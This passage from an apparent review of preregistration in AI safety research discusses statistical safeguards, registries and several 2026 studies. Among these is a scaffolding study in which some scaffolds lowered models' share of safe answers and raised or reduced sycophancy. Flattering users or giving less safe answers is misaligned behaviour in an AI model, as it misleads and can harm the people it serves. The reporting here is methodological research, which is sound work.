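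The registered verdicts were "not supported" for one study and "partially supported" for the other two. In the last study, a method for finding a direction that controls the shape of the flow worked in three of five new seeds, one short of the registered four. A result this close to the pass mark deserves some caution, whether it passes or fails. A method that works in 80% of seeds would still fall short of four in five about a quarter of the time.

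Automatic checks can fail without anyone noticing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that its authors wrote a program to enforce their registration but never connected it to the project, and found no evidence that it ever ran.

Simpler methods rely on public records. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, committed to six predictions with numerical pass marks for each model, tested each prediction once on held-out data, and reported the misses. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The study also trained models with three reserved seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication.

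Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, planned a staged study to test whether adding a difference between a model's internal states could transfer an operation, such as "next item", from numbers to letters. The model did not perform the basic tasks well enough to pass the study's strict screen, so Shan cancelled the intervention stage and designed a new study.

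Shan fixed the new study's list of 36 candidates before opening the confirmation data. Five passed in the first set of data and three in the second, but only one passed in both. Shan kept all 36 in the Holm correction, giving untested candidates a p-value of 1, so dropping candidates could not weaken the correction. The candidate that passed in both sets had an adjusted p-value of 0.007. A rerun in different software reproduced all 12 effect estimates, which is a good check on the code but adds no new data. The redesign after the failed gate was a second attempt, and readers can allow for it because Shan reported the first.

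### The preregistered study of scaffolding

The largest example in safety testing is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A scaffold is a program around a model that might give it tools, have its answers checked or split its task into parts. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 62,808 answers. The current analysis uses 60,112, after exclusions that include 2,000 answers from the wrong version of Gemini.

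A scaffold that split each question into parts lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both of the smaller drops were statistically significant, but they fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as too small to matter. Without that margin, a researcher could have presented the same 0.8-point drop as evidence of either harm or safety.

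Gringras also registered a prediction for each benchmark, and only one of the four held up. As predicted, a scaffold with a critic reduced sycophancy; the reduction was 2.1 points. However, this result comes from a sycophancy benchmark that Gringras added in an addendum, because the questions in the original registration turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras kept the old questions as a control.

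Four of the nine entries in the deviation table are marked as resolved because the current version follows the plan. The others include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and a limit on answer length that Gringras set incorrectly by accident. A separately registered second phase was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 of its questions also appear in the main study, so Gringras presents that phase's results as purely descriptive.

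One conclusion changed considerably despite registration. Gringras's project page gives a reliability of 0.00 for the models' overall safety rankings and concludes that the rankings reverse completely across benchmarks. The October 2026 revision gives a reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with anything from a useless overall score to a very good one.

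Gringras tested a fixed set of scaffolds and reported the results for all of them, so the winner's curse doesn't bias the main effects. The paper also highlights an extreme contrast, in which the same scaffold made one model 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and another 18.8 points better. Picking extremes inflates this difference a little, but with about 500 questions per model, chance can explain only a small part of it.

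### Registries and journals for safety research

AI safety experiments appear to have no dedicated registry, and no major laboratory appears to have published a policy requiring registration. Gringras used OSF, as did *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety instructions in 16 languages. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should.

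The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considered a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result, so that researchers could avoid repeating failed ideas. The author concluded that it "doesn't seem like a very good idea" and suggested small grants for writing up negative results instead. One objection was that a failed experiment is informative only if someone competent ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, who might have better uses for their time. The registry could also draw attention to dangerous research, and much work inside companies would stay private.

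The Alignment Journal, which announced its scope in 2026, wants more negative results, but mainly theoretical ones. It rejects two kinds of work without review: attack and defence results that don't engage with theory, and unprincipled training techniques judged mainly by performance. A careful finding that a steering vector doesn't work would probably need a wider theoretical point to qualify. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, the organisers said they had no plans yet to publish replications of empirical work. One of them gave low priority to accepting papers based on their study design, arguing that foundational research is less prone to publication bias.

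Machine-learning researchers have tried registered reports. Reviewers for workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 judged a paper's arguments and experimental design before its authors ran the experiments.

### Objections and replies

Fixed plans may slow exploration and discourage unexpected discoveries. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration made their work more stressful and their projects longer, although they recommended it overall. A screening team can avoid most of these problems by exploring freely and registering only the last stage. *Alignment Backfire* did something similar, labelling its first study exploratory and registering the second after that study's exploratory stage but before its confirmatory one. Registering this late gives readers less information about the search, but the final estimate is just as unbiased if the data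 are fresh.

In a 2023 paper quoted by Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues saw little benefit in registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low costs make hidden searches easier. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because rerunning the final version won't reveal earlier versions.

Low costs also make it easy to run the whole study, register the plan that worked and then claim that the study hasn't started. Disclosing the pilot history helps only if the researcher is honest. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a stronger safeguard for studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. Researchers register the full procedure and a rule for which models are eligible, then run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the procedure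 on that model.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. In one, the model judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the second day truly had fewer about half the time. They counted a false effect whenever the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. On this task, 32 of 44 false effects (73%) disappeared on the next model, as did 17 of 23 on the other task. In their preregistered run, six of seven disappeared.

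These figures don't show that a new model is better than new data. With 100 pairs of logs, a judge that answered at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would disappear in 69% of repeats, close to the reported 73%. Most of the protection may therefore come from allowing only one committed attempt. A stricter threshold would also help, such as the 59% that a conventional 5% test would require.

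For a researcher who registered on a random day in the study period, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. But the protocol suits claims about methods better than claims about one variant. A safety team often wants to know whether a variant works on one particular model, and a test on the next model can't show that. A steering vector also has to be rebuilt for each model.

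Sometimes a company withdraws the model before the study ends. The team can register a replacement in advance, or a rule for choosing one, and report its results separately. If the model's weights are open, the team can keep a copy. Vaccaro recommends archiving all inputs and outputs for models available only through a company's servers, because these models' behaviour can change even under the same version name.

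Automated researchers can register thousands of plans, which creates a newer problem. The agents in Chen and colleagues' search froze 1,601 write-ups before training. If that many useless methods were registered separately and each given a one-sided 5% test, about 80 would pass, and each could appear to be a successful preregistered study. A single registration for the whole search would avoid this if it limited the number of methods and specified one final test for the winner. Registries would also need to show which plans belong to the same project. Embargoes, which keep a plan private for a time, make unreported failures harder to spot.

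### Whether registration changes results

Most of the evidence on preregistration comes from outside AI. Vaccaro cites comparisons in psychology in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. *Preregistration Templates Special Issue Editorial* (Mellor et al.) also cites studies that associate preregistration with more null results and less p-hacking. These associations may not be causal, because researchers who register their plans may also be more careful or choose different questions. Registered reports also differ from other studies because the journal agrees to publish null results.

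There seems to be no comparison of registered and unregistered studies of safety interventions. Individual cases are hard to interpret because researchers usually collect new data when they register a plan. In Hu and Tang's work on self-improvement loops, an apparent loss of accuracy nearly disappeared in the preregistered second study. The new data alone could have produced that change, though registering a hypothesis makes it harder to leave out of the paper when it fails.
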